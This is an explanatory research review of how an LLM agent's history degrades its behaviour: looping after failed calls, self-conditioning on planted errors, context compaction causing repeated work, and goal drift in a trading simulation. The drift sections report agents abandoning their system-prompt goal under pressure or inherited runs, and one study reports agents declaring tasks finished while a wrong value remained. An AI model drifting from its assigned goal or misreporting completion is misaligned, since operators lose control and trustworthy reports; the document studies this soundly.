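In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues looked for warning signs of looping in agents that work through a command line. They tracked the entropy of each action, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of one bit, but if one of the two has a 99% probability, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. In runs that later looped, entropy drifted away from the level of normal runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

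The note is an undated post on a public Notion page. Its summary reports loop rates of 26.7% for Klear-8B-SFT and 13.7% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, both open models, but not the number of runs. Falling entropy may also be a symptom rather than a cause, since an agent on a hard task could run out of new approaches first and loop afterwards. Entropy can also be low during routine work, because that work is predictable. Raising the temperature adaptively lowered the loop rates only to 22.9% and 8.2%, respectively, so too little randomness is at most part of the explanation.

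This gradual decline is compatible with the abrupt drop in the LoopBench study because that study measured uncertainty token by token within one response, while the note compares windows of many actions.

### From repeated tokens to repeated tool calls

Chen and Wang's calculation assumes that everything in the context repeats exactly. In an agent's context, a tool result and often some new reasoning come between two identical calls. If the result is the same each time, as the strict definition of a loop requires, it becomes part of the repeated text. The calculation no longer applies if the result or the reasoning changes.

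Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether an error message stops a model from copying a failed call. The study used six small models, with 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. If *C* is the context before the call *a*, and *o* is the error message, the benefit of recording the failure is

$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C, a, o)$$

*G* was negative for all six models, meaning that the record of the failed call made them more likely to repeat it. In a choice among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that the presence of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect. A second failure of the same call made another repeat still more likely, and a more detailed error message made no measurable difference, so new observations did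 little to interrupt copying in these models.

An agent can also repeat a call without copying it from its context. Gumaan also ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks, with the model always choosing the most likely token. When the harness kept the normal record, 31% of the agent's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the harness deleted each failed call, the figure rose to 80%, because the deletion restored the context that had produced the call. Yang's advice to clear the context before a retry would therefore backfire here, although random sampling would add some variation. Blocking failed calls cut repeats to 8%, but the agent still solved only 42% of the tasks, the same as before.

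The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. When the models always chose the most likely token, the smallest one repeated the failed call in 43% of cases, but Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did. If the trend continued, the effect would reach zero somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which model is left out of the calculation, but Gumaan warns against relying on that estimate. Even if larger models copy less, they can still arrive at the same call again when their goal and the state of the task have not changed. The CodeGym agent that kept finding the same server may be an example.

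## Experiments that alter the history: later errors and drifting goals

In ordinary runs, the effects of a hard task can look like the effects of a polluted context, so some researchers write part of the record themselves. They keep the task and the next request the same, change only the agent's recorded actions, and compare what the model does next. Gumaan's tests of failed tool calls did this for a single call. Other experiments have altered whole histories to test whether a model makes more mistakes after reading many of them, and whether an agent can still pursue one goal when its record shows it pursuing another.

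### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues chose a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by making a mistake on one of many easy turns. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−30), the correct replies are 12 and −18.

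A turn counts as correct if the new total follows from the previous one, even if that total was wrong. A model that replies 13 and then −17 has therefore made one error, not two. Without this rule, a single error would make every later turn count as an error too.

With thinking off, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) were almost always right on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. Under the constant-error formula, that means an average accuracy below about 95.5% per turn, but accuracy fell as the runs went on.

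As such a run continues, the context grows longer and contains more errors. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length, and if accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors must be responsible because the length is still 100 turns.

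Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further with each increase in the planted error rate. Larger models resisted only the effect of length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they too got worse as it filled with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this self-conditioning is a side effect of models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, because a history of wrong sums also serves as a set of examples.

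Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 thinking models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step did not remove it, even when the researchers supplied written reasoning to match each planted answer. Telling a model to recheck its total on every turn did not remove it either. The Gemma 3 models did better at first with this instruction, but the checking filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from it and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

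Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why thinking works. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern is in its context. A thinking model's context also leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

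### Carrying an old error forward

A wrong number in a model's history can do lasting damage without making the model more error-prone. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, showed this with Qwen3-8B, again with thinking off. The model kept a ledger for 400 steps. For each new record, it wrote a line with the number of records so far, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Its earlier lines, including any mistakes, stayed in the context.

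With its history unaltered, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Serval then altered one past line in each of 20 runs so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20, the count was still 10 too high some 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. Under the running-sum test's scoring rule, the uncorrected runs would show no new errors because each count follows correctly from the last, but a user would still get the wrong count.

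The ledger also tests whether the model notices that it has seen something before, which an agent must do to avoid repeating work. Recognition errors rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognise late in the run, but the model missed 20 of 80 repeats from 150 steps earlier. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, once before step 200 and 39 times after it.

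Clutter broke the count even without any errors. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs, while the model's arithmetic was little affected. A reminder listing the codes already seen helped the model recognise duplicates, but it also broke the count in all 20 runs.

### Real conversations without the assistant's replies

Huang and colleagues instead removed text from the history. They took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, and had four models answer the user's later messages with different amounts of the history in view. The models were Qwen3-4B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Unlike agent runs, these chats involve no long series of tool calls, and a person reads each reply and can object to it.

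GPT-5 judged each pair of answers on quality and on whether they stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with more than 90% on both counts. The table shows how many of the four models gave answers about as good as with the full history. The researchers counted answers as about as good if the confidence intervals for the win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart.

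| What the model could see besides the current message | Quality | On topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 | 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The summaries and the single exchange used roughly an eighth of the context. Little was lost partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained requests, such as a new question on a loosely related subject. An agent's steps probably depend on each other more than these messages did, since editing a file requires knowing what is in it. The saving may therefore not carry over to agents.

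The same study had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 responses by GPT-5.2 for context pollution, in which earlier replies make a later one worse. It flagged 104 responses (14.3%), which came from 59 of the 150 conversations. The most common fault, with 39 cases, was continuing to follow an assumption or storyline from an earlier reply after the user had asked for something different. Incorrect code carried over from earlier replies accounted for 30 cases, and repeated false facts for 27.

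In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With the earlier reply in its context, the model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote the code correctly. In another conversation, the user asked for a short test function, and the model returned a version of the much longer program from the first reply.

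To rule out length, Huang and colleagues ran a filler test on the 96 cases in the three most common categories. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a random Wikipedia passage doesn't contain the false fact or abandoned storyline that the model would have to carry over.

A related experiment used maths problems, which have definite right answers. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same problems in three forms. It solved 90.2% when it received the whole problem at once, and 87.4% when the problem arrived as a list of fragments in one message. When the fragments came one at a time and the model replied to each, it solved only 65.9%, although it had the same facts by the final turn. Most of the loss therefore came with the back-and-forth, in which the model had often guessed at an answer before it had the information. When the researchers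 replaced those early replies with neutral text of the same length, the model's predictions moved closer to those it made from the complete problem.

### The same wrong answer, several times over

The largest non-thinking models in the running-sum test date from 2025. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They put a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then repeated the user's question. This exchange could appear up to ten times before the model's real turn. For coding and maths, the wrong answer was usually the model's own most common mistake.

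After five wrong turns, the three commercial models' success fell by 36% on average on coding problems and by 37% on 43 problems about shapes and intersections. Each model had already failed its coding problems once, so the coding result doesn't show how large the effect would be on easier work. In the open models, one planted mistake reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 10% to 42%, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%.

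Many of the new errors repeated the planted wrong answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four choices each, a model that picked a wrong answer at random would match the planted one a third of the time. With two planted turns, 45% to 87% of the open models' wrong answers matched it, depending on the model. With ten, the range was 75% to 99%. The models' answers also became less varied. Asked the same question 50 times, Gemma-2-9B normally gave a mixture of answers, but after ten planted turns it gave the same one every time. An agent in this state would gain nothing from retrying with the old attempts still in its context.

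A correct planted answer can also lead a model to repeat itself. When Nam and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a correct but unusual program five times, it produced the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems. This suggests an agent could get stuck on a single approach without making a mistake.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether errors do more harm when they appear as the model's own or as the user's. Lin and colleagues also placed wrong solutions next to complete problems. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when the solution appeared as the assistant's earlier work, and to 63.1% when a wrong answer came as a hint from the user. But the two were worded differently, and Lin and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a fair test of whose text influences the model more. In *Pigeonholing*, the user's errors did slightly more harm than the assistant's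 in coding and maths, but on controversial opinions the models went along with a view more often when it was presented as their own.

These conversations are also unusual because the user repeats the question without ever mentioning that the answer was wrong. A coding agent usually gets a failed test or an error message, which gives it a reason to try something else, although Gumaan's small models made little use of such messages.

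### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built an early test of it, in which an agent manages the shares of a fictional firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt sets the goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step covers a quarter of a year, in which the agent reads the news and its messages, checks prices and trades. One group of companies serves the assigned goal and another serves a competing one, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

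The drift score compares two runs. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into the right companies in an undisturbed run, and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run. Then

$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

with negative values set to zero. If an agent normally invests 80% of its money in low-emission companies but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. A separate score covers failure to sell shares that no longer fit the goal.

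In one version, the agent received critical news stories and emails from unhappy investors, none of which directly ordered it to change its goal. With a plain prompt to maximise profit, the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A prompt that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

Goal switching, in which the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary aim and then return to cutting emissions, was harder. Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase in all four models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some with temporary phases of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. However, it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares.

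A longer phase puts more text between the agent and its instructions and adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. To test distance, they replaced the whole temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower. To test pattern-matching, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with a meaningless sentence. In this version, drift rose with the number of nonsense turns.

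Distance alone therefore explains little. But the nonsense test measures copying in general more than the adoption of a goal. An agent that copied its earlier turns exactly would write more nonsense, buy nothing and get the worst possible score without adopting the profit motive. Models that drifted more in the original test also tended to do worse in this one, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

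They also had models take over each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's temporary phase than from its own. When Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's temporary phase, it bought the wrong shares for the first time. Most of these differences were not significant either. A later study made this kind of takeover its main experiment.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

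Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with thinking on and off. They changed the score to measure the portfolio at a single step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in right shares} - \text{money in wrong shares}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

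For a fund with all its money invested, this score is the share of money in the wrong companies, so a fund with 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Unlike the earlier score, which added up purchases over the run, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects itself.

Under 30 steps of pressure, all the newer models showed little or no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 steps, with the same goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal, although both had resisted the same pressure earlier. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the continuations started from the same GPT-4o mini run,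 so another run might have produced a different ranking.

Goal switching produced more inherited drift. When the new model took over after a 32-step temporary phase and 10 further steps by GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within its 10 steps. The other models mostly identified the applicable goal and put each quarter's new money into the right shares, but they kept the wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had bought.

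A model that takes over such a run inherits a portfolio as well as a record, and it will score badly if it leaves the portfolio alone. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their prompt explicitly told the agent to use the whole budget, including shares it already held. When they left that instruction out of the takeover test, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. Some of what looks like inherited drift may therefore be uncertainty about whether to undo trades the model didn't make.

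Only one of their altered-record tests used the agent's own history. A model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change, and ran the same model for 10 more steps. They counted it as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably and immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept seeking profit, while Claude with thinking usually switched. The trades in the record had been right when the agent made them, so this failure came from precedent rather than from mistakes in the history.

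Agents inherited less drift in a second simulation, in which they ordered a hospital queue with instructions to put insured patients first. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a noticeable amount of drift. After a goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B and non-thinking Gemini failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think inheritance may be weaker here because the task is simpler, since the agent has fewer tools and only has to sort a list. They ran each hospital test with only five random seeds.

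### Where thinking protects a model

Thinking eliminated self-conditioning when models did sums, but in the trading simulation it protected only some models from inherited drift. These findings suggest that thinking is not a general defence against a bad history.

| Test | With thinking off | With thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum after wrong answers | All models tested got worse | Qwen3 stayed stable |
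| Shape problems after wrong answers | GPT-4.1 got worse | Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse |
| Trading, takeover of a run under pressure | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered; Gemini and Claude did so only partly |
| Trading, takeover after a 32-step temporary goal | No model fully recovered | Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered |
| Trading, own history with a new goal | Gemini switched; Qwen3-235B and Claude did not | GPT, Gemini and Claude switched |

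No thinking model appears in both the running-sum and the trading tests, so the difference in results could come from the models. The Qwen3 models that were stable on sums might also have resisted inherited drift, and Claude with thinking might have self-conditioned on sums. *Pigeonholing* adds to the doubt, because wrong answers in Gemini 2.5 Pro's history made it worse at the shape problems even though it thinks before it answers. However, Nam and colleagues limited it to 2,048 thinking tokens.

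The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. In the running sum, the prompt still contains everything needed to find the right total, and a correct reply completes the turn. A trading agent that has worked out the right goal still has to sell the shares that don't fit it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on generally adopted a new goal after its own profit-seeking run, but struggled to return to the assigned goal after taking over GPT-4o mini's run.

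The safest conclusion is that thinking helps a model recognise what it should be doing. Whether it then repairs the problems left by earlier steps depends on the model, the task and how clearly the repair is requested in the prompt.

### From planted histories to natural ones

Planting errors in a model's history shows that the history can cause later failures. The method works only if models treat the planted text as their own, and at least one did so readily. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's side of a conversation with filler, its reply to the user included an apology and the words "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

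But the experimenter decides how many errors to plant, so the results don't show how much harm the errors in an ordinary run would do. In Serval's ledger, where the mistakes were the model's own, Qwen3-8B got its arithmetic wrong on fewer than 0.5% of steps throughout. On one machine, the error rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the earlier rate, but the uncertainty ranged from a slight fall to more than a doubling. With so few errors in the record, self-conditioning may have had little effect. Zhao tested the same model on arithmetic chains and likewise attributed most of the decline to the growing lists of numbers in the prompt. A history in which every answer is wrong is more informative about an agent that has already gone badly off course than about an ordinary run.

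Planted and natural errors may also differ in kind. A model tends to make mistakes where it is weak, so it may be unable to correct them even with a clean context. Nam and colleagues found a sign of this when they trained small models on conversations with planted errors. The models became much better at ignoring planted errors, but the training didn't always help them improve on their own live attempts. The researchers suggest that a model in a live run has to overcome both the influence of its earlier answer and the difficulty that led to it.

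Sinha and colleagues made a rough estimate for real agents by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in 20% of failed runs on GAIA, which sets research questions, 33% on WebShop, a shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. For example, one WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They couldn't establish from the logs alone that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

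A real agent's mistakes also change things outside the context, as the broken code did in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had saved a wrong value while filling in a plan. They edited the record but not the plan, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. Adding a truthful note about the mistake, with the correct value, raised the share of later entries that the model got right to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. Rewriting the record so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the plan still contained the wrong one. A clean history could only help in the running-sum test, but here the next model could also use the visible error to see what needed fixing.

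Naturally occurring errors may not look like errors in the record. Pakhomov and colleagues took their cases from unedited runs, in which agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those runs (37%), the plan still contained a wrong value, and the agent's record showed only a message confirming that the value had been saved.

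## Experiments on summarised histories: why agents redo finished work

Compaction removes failed attempts, duplicate listings and stale conclusions, which should help if errors and clutter in the context do harm. But the removed text is also the agent's only record of what it has done. An agent that can't see that it has already run a search has as much reason to run it as it did the first time. Gumaan found that a very small model repeated failed calls more often when the harness deleted them. Summaries can have a similar effect on much larger models.

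### Loop rates with and without summaries

Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks, with up to 30 turns per task. They instructed the model to keep exact values, tool results and its past actions when writing summaries. Even so, the loop rate rose from 29.0% with full history to 51.0% when the harness compacted at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. The share of tasks solved fell from 31.7% with full history to 25.1% at 4,096 tokens and 20.0% at 2,048.

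Compacted runs were also longer, averaging 15.0 steps compared with 12.2, which gave them more chances to loop. But even among steps 6 to 10, 22.3% were exact repeats with summaries at 4,096 tokens, compared with 6.8% with full history. Looser repetition changed much less. Near-duplicate calls, which use the same tool with slightly different arguments or get the same result from different arguments, fell from 46.7% of actions to 34.3%.

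The size of the effect varied between models, and Llama-3.1-8B showed none.

| Model | Compaction threshold (tokens) | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1,400 | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1,400 | 40.0% | 52.7% |
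| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,400 | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The Gemini rows cover all 300 tasks, including short runs that never reached the compaction threshold. The study's headline result is a larger effect, with Gemini 3.1 Pro looping 2.9 times as often under compaction. That figure compares the full-history rate on all 300 tasks (21.3%) with the rate in only the 139 runs long enough to trigger compaction (61.9%). Long runs loop more often even without compaction, partly because looping makes a run longer, so counting only long runs in the compacted group selects for loops.

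In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare the same 139 tasks in both settings. The full-history agent looped on 33.1% of them, which reduces the ratio to 1.9. This comparison still selects tasks by the length of the compacted run, but using only full-history runs long enough to trigger compaction gives a similar ratio, 1.8. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the matched rates were 40.8% and 47.1%. With only one run of each setting, this difference of about 12 tasks could be chance.

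### Removing one call from the record

To test whether the missing record causes the repetition, Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories from compacted Qwen3-8B runs, each ending just before the model's next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest tool call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

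The record's wording made little difference to how often the model repeated a call. In a related test at 150 points where the agent had gone on to loop, the model repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record in view, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 16.5% with the same statement inside the summary. With no record, the rate was 43.3%. The five versions were equally long, so context length doesn't explain the difference.

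In tests at another 150 looping points, the record's effect weakened as the run continued. The model repeated a call 4.9% of the time immediately after making it. By the point where it had looped, it repeated the call 16.5% of the time with the record still there and 53.3% without it. The record had less effect where repeating made sense. At 80 points where an earlier repeat of the same call had returned something new, the model tried it again 51.7% of the time with the record and 64.8% without it.

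Chen and colleagues also give a formal version of the problem. Two histories, one in which the agent has made a call and one in which it hasn't, can lead to the same summary. The model then has no way to tell whether the call would be new. Suppose that, given what the model can see, every call it makes after compaction has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat. If the agent averages at most $\varepsilon$ repeats per task, the average number of such calls, $W$, satisfies

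$$E[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

When $\delta$ is 0.2, an agent can average no more than 2.5 calls per task if it is to average at most half a repeat. Unless its context distinguishes finished from unfinished work, the agent can reduce repeats only by making fewer calls.

### Repeats of calls still in view

Missing records can't explain every loop, because in 25.2% of the compacted runs Qwen3-8B repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. The first figure is close to the 29.0% loop rate with full history, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the added loops come from summarised calls. The similarity doesn't quite prove that compaction had no effect on repeats of calls still in context, because a compacted agent has fewer of those calls to repeat.

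Listing past actions in the summary did little to prevent loops, though it should have prevented the extra ones if missing records caused them. The loop rate was 57.3% with the standard summary, 52.0% when the summary included a trace of every executed call, 54.0% when it warned against repeating them, and 62.7% when it kept a ledger of actions tried. Each method was run once on 300 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the ledger may not really be worse than the standard summary. With all three lists, the loop rate was still far above the full-history rate.

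This seems to conflict with the test in which a single line in the summary worked almost as well as the original record. One possible reason is that the researchers wrote that line, whereas in a real run the model writes the list and may leave calls out. Another is that a record can make a repeat unlikely at each step and still leave a high loop rate over the whole run. If an agent has a 3.3% chance of repeating its latest call at each step, about a third of 12-step runs will contain a repeat.

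### The first actions after a compaction

A summary may also record that a job is done without keeping its result. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do in that case. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks in simulated phone apps by writing code that calls the apps' functions. The agent and the summariser were both MiniMax-M3.

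At each of 590 compactions, the researchers restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue from two different contexts. One contained the recent actions and results in full, plus any earlier summary, and the other contained the new summary and only the latest turn in full. They ran 4,640 continuations, each up to five actions long. Because both versions start from the same state, task difficulty can't explain a difference between them.

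After the new summary, the first action failed more often, with an average of 10.8 more errors per 100 continuations. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often. That increase was small on the first action (3.1 per 100), grew on the second and remained through the fifth. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first makes errors because it no longer has details it needs, then uses further actions to recover them. Their count of repeated calls includes those that return something new, so it isn't comparable with CodeGym loop rates.

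*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, shows how this happens. In one case, an agent had to read an internet bill, identify the user's roommates and send each of them a payment request. It had already read the instructions for logging in to two apps, but the summary only mentioned this and described the instructions in general terms. The agent then opened them again and logged in to each app separately. It finished the task every time, but took 14 further steps on average instead of 9.

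Rereading the instructions was a sensible response to losing them. The strict test would still count it as a loop if the text came back unchanged, so some of the extra loops under compaction come from agents recovering lost information. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found the same effect in software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.7 normally reread files 10.9 times per task. Summaries added 2.4 rereads, and three methods that discard old tool output added 3.8 to 5.0. Almost all the extra steps were file rereads, while editing and testing decreased.

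As *Context Compaction Theory* points out, the summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need, so even a careful summary may leave out something important. Some harnesses let the agent consult the original text. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), Claude Code tells the model after compaction that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript. The coding agent Pi tells the model only that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

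### Losing track of where the task stands

Agents also carry on after the work is finished. In their August study, Min and colleagues returned to the point where each compacted run had ended and sampled the next action ten times from three contexts. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had the summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% with plain truncation, which drops the oldest turns and keeps the latest ones word for word. The summary also did worse at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

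They then measured how much recent events still influence the agent after being summarised. They compared the agent's probabilities for its next call with those it produced from the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when an older summary replaced the early history and recent events appeared in full. It was 0.233 when the summary covered the recent events too, and 0.289 when they were missing altogether. By this measure, summarising recent events preserved only about 40% of the benefit of keeping them in full. The study can't establish whether the summary left out important details or the agent failed to use what was there.

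Keeping the agent's plan doesn't seem to make up for dropping older messages. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B 30 household tasks in ALFWorld and ran each one five times. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with full history and in 22.0% when the harness kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages. It succeeded in 20.7% with the plan pinned in the context and in 24.7% with occasional reminders of the plan.

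Mehta and Datta treat these figures as descriptive, because the results for individual tasks no longer exist and the methods kept different amounts of text. Chen and colleagues cite the study as showing that removing plans hurts performance, but the harness also removed observations and past actions. A plan lists what the agent intended to do, and without the observations and past actions, the agent may not know how much of the plan it has finished.

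Their main experiment measured how much the plan affected the model's internal state by replaying the same actions with and without the exchange in which the model had written its plan. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the two states fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the difference grew over the run, to about 0.13. The model's later reasoning often restates parts of the plan, and both versions included that reasoning, so a small difference doesn't mean the plan is safe to delete.

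### From reliable to occasional success

Compaction often makes an agent less consistent at a task before it makes the task impossible. On 168 AppWorld test tasks with a 4,096-token budget, summaries reduced the share that MiniMax-M3 solved in both of two runs from 77.4% to 59.5%. The share it solved at least once fell less, from 94.0% to 83.3%, so the share it solved in exactly one run rose from 16.6% to 23.8%. That share would not have risen if compaction had only made some tasks unsolvable and had not affected the others.

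In their September study, Min and colleagues asked whether this damage builds up evenly or comes from a few bad summaries. Their main experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. They took 197 compactions from 82 AppWorld runs and continued each one nine times from the context just before it and nine times from the summary. The runs went on to the end with no further compaction. For a compaction at step *t*, the harm is

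$$H_t = \text{success rate without the summary} - \text{success rate with it}$$

They prove that the expected sum of these harms over a run equals the total success lost to compaction.

Summaries often caused extra work but rarely did serious harm. On AppWorld, the summary lengthened the rest of the run at 151 of the 197 compactions, but by more than five steps at only 12. It lowered the success rate by more than half at 11. Most compactions in failed runs did no measurable harm, while 27 in successful runs made success less likely. On OfficeBench and τ²-Bench Retail, about half of the compactions lengthened the run (109 of 211 and 95 of 200). Random variation alone could produce that, so the evidence that extra work is common comes mainly from AppWorld.

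In one of the harmful cases, the user wanted the total received from coworkers. The agent had found 36 payments worth 1,676 but hadn't yet checked who had sent them, and the summary gave 1,676 as the answer. The agent reached the correct total, 786, in all three continuations from the earlier context but in only one of three from the summary. Compaction created a false conclusion, and the agent did too little work rather than repeating finished work.

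### Truncation compared with summaries

Summaries may cause trouble by blurring recent events. Plain truncation keeps those events exact, but the evidence conflicts on whether it works better. On 147 AppWorld development tasks, truncation matched or slightly beat summaries for MiniMax-M3 at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. It fell behind only at the smallest budget, where it succeeded on 42.2% of tasks, compared with 72.8% for summaries. On CodeGym, truncation at 4,096 tokens was the worst of the methods that Chen and colleagues tried with Qwen3-8B. It looped in 65.3% of runs and solved 18.0% of tasks, compared with 57.3% and 25.1% for summaries.

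In their August study, Min and colleagues point out that AppWorld lets an agent fetch information again. When truncation removes an old result from the context, the result is still in the app, so the agent may need some extra calls but no information is destroyed. CodeGym agents can repeat many of their calls too, but the CodeGym study counts calls that return the same result as before as loops. This explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because agents with truncated histories also solved fewer CodeGym tasks.

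Results on the AppWorld test tasks count more directly against this explanation. All three models had the same apps, 4,096-token budget and summary prompt, but truncation worked clearly better than summaries for one model and far worse for another.

| Agent | All tasks: truncation | All tasks: summaries | Easy: truncation | Easy: summaries | Hard: truncation | Hard: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
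| MiniMax-M3 | 63.7% | 71.4% | 92.1% | 87.7% | 33.3% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 58.3% | 46.1% | 93.0% | 80.7% | 27.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.2% | 78.6% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 18.5% | 62.4% |

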